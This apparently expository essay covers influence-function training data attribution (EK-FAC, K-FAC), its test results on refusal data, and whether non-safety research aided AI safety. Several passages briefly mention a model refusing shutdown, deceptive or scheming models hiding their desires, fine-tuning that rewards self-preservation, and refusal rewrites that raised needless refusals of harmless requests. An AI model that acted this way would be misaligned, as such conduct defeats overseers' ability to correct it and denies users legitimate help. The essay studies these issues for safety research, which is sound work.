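Unlike a fact, a general tendency may not have identifiable sources in the training data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tested whether EK-FAC could find the fine-tuning examples that teach a model to admit when a question has no answer. For each of four models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, the researchers took the 2.5% of examples with the most positive or most negative influence and either deleted them or doubled their weight. They then fine-tuned the model again with the data in the same order.

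The effects were often no larger than those of changing random examples, and were sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the weights by other amounts revealed no pattern either.

Rewriting the same examples worked much better. The researchers kept each question and replaced the response with either a refusal or an answer to the question. Both changes shifted the model's behaviour in the intended direction more than rewriting random examples did.

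A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, gave similar results. The table shows the largest model's scores on HarmBench, a standard test of such refusals, where higher means safer. The unmodified model scored 0.841.

| Change to the fine-tuning examples | Examples with the most positive influence on refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
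| Rewrite the answers as refusals | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the answers as compliance | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the top-ranked examples lowered the score, but it would have raised the score if the influence estimates were accurate. Deleting those examples did less damage than deleting random ones. The rewriting results are useful to anyone who wants to change a model, but they don't show that the estimates are accurate, because an influence score predicts the effect of giving an existing example more or less weight, and rewriting replaces the example. They do show that EK-FAC found questions on the right subject.

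As a side effect, rewriting answers as refusals lowered the model's score from 0.516 to 0.252 on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of harmless requests.

By contrast, Yu and colleagues greatly reduced factual accuracy by removing documents, and Kowal and colleagues successfully filtered out bad behaviour. Redundancy may explain much of the difference. When a fact appears in a limited number of documents, a model can't learn it from the data that remains after they are removed. But thousands of fine-tuning examples may encourage a model to be cautious, and a pretrained model is already somewhat cautious, so the other 97.5% of the data can make up for the loss. Kowal and colleagues had a much more specific target, and half of each dataset they used was harmful.

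### Whether methods agree with each other

The choice of attribution method matters because different methods can rank the same training data differently. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models, each fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods relied on gradients, the model's activations, separate embedding models or shared words. Agreement between these families was low across models and datasets.

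Surprisingly, plain gradients and gradients adjusted by the inverse Hessian had almost no rank correlation on average. Yet Schoenegger and Roth found that, given two documents' scores under one method, a simple classifier could usually predict which document the other method ranked higher. They conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents even when their full rankings differ.

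The design of the classifier suggests a less reassuring explanation. It has a single adjustable number, which they fit separately for each query, and that number can be negative. Suppose two methods put 25% of pairs in the same order and 75% in the opposite order. The classifier learns to reverse the first method's ranking and is right 75% of the time. Its accuracy for a query is roughly

$$\frac{1+|\tau|}{2},$$

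where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. High accuracy together with an average correlation near zero would mean that the two rankings agree for some queries and are reversed for others. A reversed ranking is no help to someone reading the top of the list.

The comparison covered 1,000 random documents per model, so it provides little evidence about the very highest-ranked documents. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, since two methods can share the same error.

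### The figures side by side

The table collects the main results. Recovery scores are the share of known examples found unless the row says otherwise.

| Method | Test | Model | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Leave-one-out correlation, *dattri-LLM* | 7 billion parameters | 0.40 | 57 minutes for 64 queries |
| TrackStar | Same | Same | 0.37 | 6 minutes |
| EK-FAC, compressed gradients | Same | Same | 0.30 | 2 minutes |
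| MAGIC | Retraining without random 1% subsets, Ilyas and Engstrom | Small image classifier | 0.96 | 3 to 5 training runs per query |
| EK-FAC | Recovery of made-up functions, Yu and colleagues | 4 billion parameters | 0.70 with 1 document, 0.45 with 50 | About 2,400 processor-hours for the main set of tests |
| TRAK | Same | Same | About 0.9 with 1 document, below 0.1 with 50 | Included above |
| SOURCE | Same | Same | Below 0.35 | Included above |
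| K-FAC | Share of top ten with the target construction, Sindlinger and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | 30% to 86% | 1,730 processor-hours for the whole study |
| LiSSA | Top example of the right kind, Li and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, LoRA | 0.3% to 98% | – |
| RepSim | Same | Same | 88.5% to 100% | – |

Only rows that share a test can be compared: the first three, the three from Yu and colleagues, and the last two. MAGIC's 0.96 and EK-FAC's 0.40 come from different models and different kinds of retraining, so the gap between them does not measure how much better MAGIC is. The two 7-billion-parameter entries can't be compared either, because one test measures correlation with the effect of leaving examples out and the other counts examples of the right kind. For computing requirements, only the times in the first three rows can be compared directly, and they exclude training the model.

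## What the case shows about research done without a safety purpose

Frank Hampel wanted to know how bad data distort an estimate, and James Martens and Roger Grosse wanted to train networks faster. In 2023 their work came together in a study of why a language model might refuse to be shut down. It is tempting to treat this history as an argument for funding research that has no safety purpose. The argument needs six premises:

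1. The people who built the components weren't working on AI safety.
2. The components came from unrelated fields.
3. Tracing a language model's behaviour to its training data required combining them.
4. Nobody could have foreseen the combination.
5. The result helps to make AI safer.
6. One success of this kind justifies a general policy.

### What the researchers were trying to do

Hampel came to his subject partly by luck. A professor in Göttingen, whose field was ergodic theory, showed him Huber's 1964 paper and encouraged him to go to Berkeley on a one-year exchange scholarship. Hampel stayed to finish his doctorate. Erich Lehmann, his official adviser, later wrote that Lehmann himself had "essentially no input" and that his task was to encourage Hampel and stay out of the way, according to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Obituary* (2018). Hampel's aims were purely statistical,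 and in 1974 he presented the influence curve as a way to study how estimators behave close to a standard model.

The later papers name their sponsors.

| Work | Main aim | Support acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| K-FAC, 2015 | Faster training | Google, the Canadian research council NSERC, University of Toronto |
| Influence functions for deep learning, 2017 | Explaining predictions, debugging models | Future of Life Research Award, Microsoft Research Faculty Fellowship |
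| EK-FAC, 2018 | Faster training | Calcul Québec, Compute Canada, the research institute CIFAR, Facebook |

The 2017 paper is an exception to the first premise. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, paid for part of the work that brought influence functions into deep learning. It had started a grants programme for AI safety in 2015. Koh and Liang also thank Jacob Steinhardt, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the year before. Yet their paper reads like mainstream machine learning and does not discuss the dangers of advanced AI. It gives ordinary reasons for wanting explanations, such as improving models and telling people why a system made a decision that affects them, and it treats attacks through training data as a security risk.

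The other three strands had no safety purpose, but that doesn't make them undirected. George and colleagues open their paper by complaining that the best systems take days to train, and two large technology companies helped pay for K-FAC and EK-FAC. Only Hampel's thesis comes close to research driven by curiosity, and even robust statistics had a practical use in protecting analyses from bad data. At most, the case supports research aimed at goals other than safety. One of those goals was faster AI development, which some people worried about AI would rather not encourage.

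### The same formula in both fields

The second premise fails on the mathematics. For a model fitted by maximum likelihood, the influence of an observation $z$ on the parameters is

$$\mathrm{IF}(z) = F^{-1}\, s(z,\theta),$$

where $s$ is the gradient of the log-probability and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. The natural-gradient step, which K-FAC approximates, is

$$\delta = -F^{-1}\,\nabla J(\theta).$$

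The loss $J$ is the average negative log-probability of the training examples, so its gradient is the average of the scores with the sign reversed. Substituting this gives

$$\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F^{-1} s(z_i,\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{IF}(z_i).$$

A full natural-gradient step is therefore the average of the training examples' influence functions, computed at the current parameters.

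For example, if the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 are modelled as a normal distribution with variance 1, then $F = 1$. When the current estimate of their centre is 3, the influences are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 7. Their average is 1, and a step of that size moves the estimate to 4, the mean. The influences are then −3, −2, −1, 0 and 6, which add up to zero, so training stops. An optimizer needs only the average, but attribution needs the individual influences, which are still informative when the average is zero.

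Ronald Fisher had used this step to fit statistical models decades before Hampel's thesis or Amari's work on the natural gradient, and statisticians call it Fisher scoring. Both fields drew on it. Koh and Liang also knew of the connection to optimization. They described the influence formula as a single Newton step, called multiplying by an inverse Hessian "well-studied in second-order optimization", and cited Martens's 2010 paper among their sources for doing it.

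People still had to connect two fields with separate journals, problems and habits, but the shared formula makes the reuse of K-FAC less a happy accident than an example of how widely a general mathematical tool can apply. That is arguably a better argument for basic research than serendipity, because it gives a reason to expect more cases like it.

### One researcher in both fields

The strands also shared an author. Grosse co-wrote the 2015 K-FAC paper, the 2022 paper on the proximal Bregman response function and the 2023 study of language models. One of the people who built K-FAC helped apply it to language models, so no outsider had to discover an obscure method from another field.

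Grosse's aims had changed in between. By his own account, he had studied how networks train to improve their speed, generalization and estimates of uncertainty, and he now applies that understanding to alignment. The Future of Life Institute, which had supported the 2017 paper, also lists him among its researchers. In his profile there, *Roger Grosse*, he writes that his research so far had mainly been about understanding and improving neural networks, and that he intended to focus on safety as much as he could while maintaining the quality of his research.

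Grosse told University of Toronto Magazine that he had long followed the arguments about AI risk and had more or less accepted them, "but I thought that was far away." As late as 2019, he would have said that deep learning could do amazing things but couldn't reason. Rapid progress changed his mind about the timing. According to CIFAR's *Roger Grosse*, the institute appointed him to a research chair in 2017 and renewed it in 2023. The page describes his recent work as monitoring and reducing potential catastrophic risks. He worked on the 2023 study as a visiting researcher at Anthropic and has since joined its alignment staff. In 2024 he received a fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, whose page *Roger Grosse* lists his project under alignment.

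This makes the role of undirected research harder to isolate. Research on optimization produced K-FAC and gave one researcher the expertise to adapt it. But he began using it for safety because he had become worried about safety, and otherwise the method might not have been applied there.

### Why a slow optimizer made a fast influence estimate

K-FAC's inverses go out of date during training, so they have to be recomputed. Martens and Grosse did this every 20 updates, which would mean inverting every factor 5,000 times in a run of 100,000 updates. On their face-image network, whose layers had up to 2,000 units, the matrix computations accounted for much of the difference in time per step between the two versions of K-FAC. George and colleagues recomputed their eigenvectors every 50 to 500 updates for the same reason.

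An influence analysis decomposes each factor only once, because the model no longer changes. K-FAC had to justify its overhead as an optimizer because SGD and Adam need little more than a gradient for each step, but its computation looked light next to that of LiSSA, an influence method that may need thousands of rounds for a single query.

Using K-FAC for influence estimation instead of training also made its approximation errors more harmful. In training, an inaccurate step does limited harm because another step follows. Martens and Grosse explain that K-FAC's momentum builds up a better solution over many updates, which compensates for errors in the approximate matrix. An influence estimate multiplies by the inverse of that matrix only once, so errors that an optimizer could tolerate directly affect the ranking of training examples. This is a reason to prefer EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues.

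### Whether the combination was necessary

In *Challenges in Scalable Training Data Attribution*, a talk from April 2024, Grosse said two problems had kept influence functions from working on large networks. Computing with the Hessian was difficult, and influence functions can't capture an optimizer's implicit bias, its tendency to reach certain solutions when many would fit the data equally well. K-FAC helps only with the first problem. He proposed addressing both by differentiating through the training procedure, but the resulting method, SOURCE, still uses EK-FAC for its curvature, so it isn't fully independent of K-FAC.

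Some later attribution methods draw less on K-FAC, including TrackStar, MAGIC and the simple activation methods that Kowal and colleagues tested. They show that attribution would probably have advanced without K-FAC, but not that anyone could have done the 2023 study that year without it.

EK-FAC's advantage over LiSSA in the full search could have been small or decisive, depending on how many training sequences LiSSA would have needed in each round. Suppose LiSSA takes 5,000 rounds per query and each Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as a gradient. With one sequence per round, a batch of 50 queries would need 250,000 products, adding only 2.5% to the 10 million gradients the search itself required. With 100 sequences per round to reduce the noise, the batch would need 25 million products, more than tripling the total computation.

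EK-FAC's advantage over LiSSA is much clearer in experiments with invented sentences. To test a sentence about the president of Astrobia, a made-up country, Grosse and colleagues needed gradients for only a handful of training sentences, so with LiSSA nearly all the computation would have gone into the inverse products. EK-FAC made it practical to test one sentence after another.

The study's best-confirmed finding may not have needed curvature at all. For one token in a training text $z$ and one in a query $q$, the plain product of the two gradients in a layer is

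$$\big(a_q^\top a_z\big)\big(g_q^\top g_z\big),$$

where $a$ is the layer's input and $g$ its output gradient. This has the same form as the K-FAC version, with the two inverse matrices removed. It too is close to zero if the inputs in the two texts have nothing in common, so it also predicts that a fact learned in one order does little for the other. Berglund and colleagues, and separately Allen-Zhu and Li, demonstrated the failure that year without using an influence function.

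K-FAC was important to this study, which also found that leaving out the curvature made the rankings much worse. But it is doubtful that attribution for language models in general depended on K-FAC.

### How much anyone could have foreseen

In 1968 nobody could have planned to use influence functions on language models, because neither the models nor the training methods existed. The use of K-FAC was easier to foresee. The problem it solves, multiplying a vector by an inverse curvature matrix, comes up in several parts of machine learning, and researchers had been moving solutions between those parts for years.

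Pruning is one example. It makes a network smaller by deleting weights that matter little. In 1992, Babak Hassibi and David Stork estimated how much the loss rises when one deletes a weight $\theta_q$ and lets the others adjust:

$$\Delta J = \frac{\theta_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}.$$

If the Hessian has rows $(4,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and the first weight is 1 at the minimum, deleting that weight and letting the second adjust raises the loss by 1.5, because the first diagonal entry of $H^{-1}$ is 1/3. If the second weight could not adjust, the loss would rise by 2. Pruning requires estimating the effect of removing a parameter, and leave-one-out attribution requires estimating the effect of removing a training example. Both estimates need the inverse Hessian to account for how the rest of the model responds.

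Tom Heskes's 2000 paper *On "Natural" Learning and Pruning in Multilayered Perceptrons* presented a Kronecker approximation that was the closest forerunner of K-FAC, and it already covered both training and pruning. In 2019, Chaoqi Wang, Grosse and colleagues returned to the idea in *EigenDamage*, which prunes a network in K-FAC's eigenvector directions.

The Laplace approximation is another use. It measures how uncertain a trained network's parameters are by placing a normal distribution around them, wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it is steep. For $N$ training examples, the covariance is roughly $(NH)^{-1}$, which is again too large to compute for a whole network. Hippolyt Ritter, Aleksandar Botev and David Barber used K-FAC's factors instead in *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks* (2018). Leaving out the prior, one can then draw a plausible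 weight matrix for a layer as

$$W = W^\star + \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\, B^{-1/2} E A^{-1/2},$$

where $W^\star$ holds the trained weights, $E$ is a matrix of independent standard normal numbers, and $A$ and $B$ are the layer's K-FAC factors. As with influence functions, the network is already trained and the factors need inverting only once.

By 2019, a specialist could see that K-FAC was useful for much more than optimization. Two years earlier, Koh and Liang had identified the inverse Hessian as an obstacle to using influence functions, so using K-FAC to approximate it was a reasonable next step.

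Specialists could not easily have foreseen how well Kronecker-factored curvature would work for influence functions, or how much that would matter. Even Grosse and his collaborators expected little from EK-FAC when they first tried it on influence functions. The technical reuse was still easier to predict than the reason for wanting it, since few people in 2015 would have predicted that a chatbot's reply about being shut down would be a serious research topic eight years later.

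### Whether the result helps safety

In the 2023 talk, Grosse argued for influence functions by pointing to the limits of observing a model's behaviour. A deceptive model might try to persuade people that it has certain desires or lacks certain abilities, and its outputs alone would not expose it. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's computation piece by piece, might eventually do so, but it starts from small components. Influence functions start from a whole behaviour and work backwards, and he called them one of the few tools that can do this directly.

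Grosse described several uses. If a search of the entire training set found no example similar to a program the model had written, that would suggest the model had not merely memorized it. Interpretability researchers could also use influential sequences to decide which weights to examine. He cared most about fine-tuning, because if a model ever began to scheme against its developers, he expected the cause to be an unintended consequence of the fine-tuning objective. Discussing the shutdown reply in an interview with University of Toronto Magazine, he said that a model that echoes science fiction worries him much less than one whose training has rewarded self-preservation. His projects for young researchers, listed on his page at MATS, an AI safety mentoring programme, include using attribution to study emergent misalignment.

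Most of this is still a plan. The 2023 study covered only pretraining, so it could not test the fine-tuning explanation that concerns him most. Tests on fine-tuning data have had mixed results. Li and colleagues concluded that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. Kowal and colleagues had the clearest practical success, filtering out harmful examples, but their filtering often worked about as well without influence functions.

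Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), argue that safety researchers should avoid work that also makes AI systems generally more capable, and should judge research by whether it improves the balance between safety and capability. K-FAC does badly by that standard because it was designed to speed up training. The harm seems limited so far, mainly because Adam remained the standard optimizer. Influence scores can also serve capability research, as when Schioppa and colleagues used them to choose better data for a translation system.

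Influence functions have helped researchers form and test ideas about how language models generalize, which has some value for safety. It's harder to point to a danger they have prevented.

### Two studies that traced successes backwards

Even if this case were a clear success, it would be only one case, chosen because it worked. Two American studies from the 1960s examined many more successes and reached opposite conclusions.

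In Project Hindsight, the US Department of Defense examined 20 weapons systems to identify the earlier research that had made them better than their predecessors. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson summarized the results in *Science* in 1967. TRACES (*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, 1968) was a study for the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research. It traced the origins of five innovations, including the oral contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope.

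| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Successes examined | 20 weapons systems | 5 innovations |
| Key research events | 710 | About 340 |
| Share without a practical mission | 0.3% | 70% |
| Remainder | 91% technology, almost 9% directed science | 20% mission-oriented research, 10% development |
| Period covered | Mostly the previous 20 years | Often 50 years or more |

Each result suited the organization that paid for it, but much of the difference between the results comes from how the studies were designed. In TRACES, research without a practical mission was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation, so a study that mostly looked back 20 years would have missed it. Sherwin and Isenson recognized that every system relied on older theories such as classical mechanics and electromagnetism, but they counted recent advances, which were mostly engineering.

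The history of influence functions would also look different depending on how far back one counts. The 20 years before 2023 include Martens's optimizer from 2010, K-FAC, LiSSA, the 2017 revival, EK-FAC and the response-function paper. Nearly all of these had a practical aim, so the history would look like a success for directed research. Going back another 40 years would be equally valid, and it would add Huber, Hampel, Jaeckel and Cook in statistics, Pearlmutter's method for Hessian-vector products and Amari's natural gradient, shifting the balance towards theory.

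A more serious problem with both studies is that they began with successes. They measured what share of successes depended on undirected research, but a funder needs to know what share of undirected research leads to success. For example, if 1% of 50,000 undirected projects eventually helped with safety, and 5% of 1,000 safety projects did, the undirected projects would produce 500 successes and the safety projects 50. Tracing those successes backwards would show that 91% came from undirected research, even though a safety project was five times as likely to succeed.

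K-FAC was one of many attempts to make second-order training practical. Most of the others never became tools for safety research, and a history that begins with the 2023 study leaves them out.

### The best case on each side

In his classic 1939 defence of undirected research, *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, Abraham Flexner argued that most discoveries of great practical value had come from people driven by curiosity, so institutions should leave scholars free. The influence-function case supports a modest version of this argument. A funder who wanted to make AI safer in 1968 would have had no reason to support a thesis on robust estimation, and one who planned around the state of AI in 2015 might have passed over K-FAC. If people can't predict which problems will matter, it makes sense to maintain a broad stock of methods and of researchers who understand them. Those researchers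 can change direction, as Grosse did, faster than a new field can train its own.

Critics can accept all of this and still object to the policy. Google, Facebook and public agencies were already funding optimization research because faster training was valuable to them or the research fell within their remit. A grant from a safety funder would have added little to that work, whereas few others were funding safety research. The method might also have reached safety research sooner if someone had been looking for it. Koh and Liang's paper and EK-FAC were both in print by 2018, five years before the language-model study, though language models large enough to show the most interesting results came later. Research that speeds up AI development also leaves less time to use any safety tools it happens to produce.

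The critics have the better argument about how to spend limited safety money. The defenders' case is stronger for universities and national research budgets, which serve many purposes and can wait decades for results. The history does give safety researchers a reason to read the optimization and statistics literature and to recruit people from those fields, since they can do both without paying for the original research.

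A fairer test of the general policy would choose the research first and then see what came of it. One could draw random samples of optimization papers from 2015 and of papers written with a safety purpose. The optimization sample might include K-FAC, but it would also include papers that led nowhere. Reviewers who don't know the hypothesis would then judge how much each paper had contributed to safety ten years later. The comparison would also need to account for the money spent and any contribution to making AI more capable.
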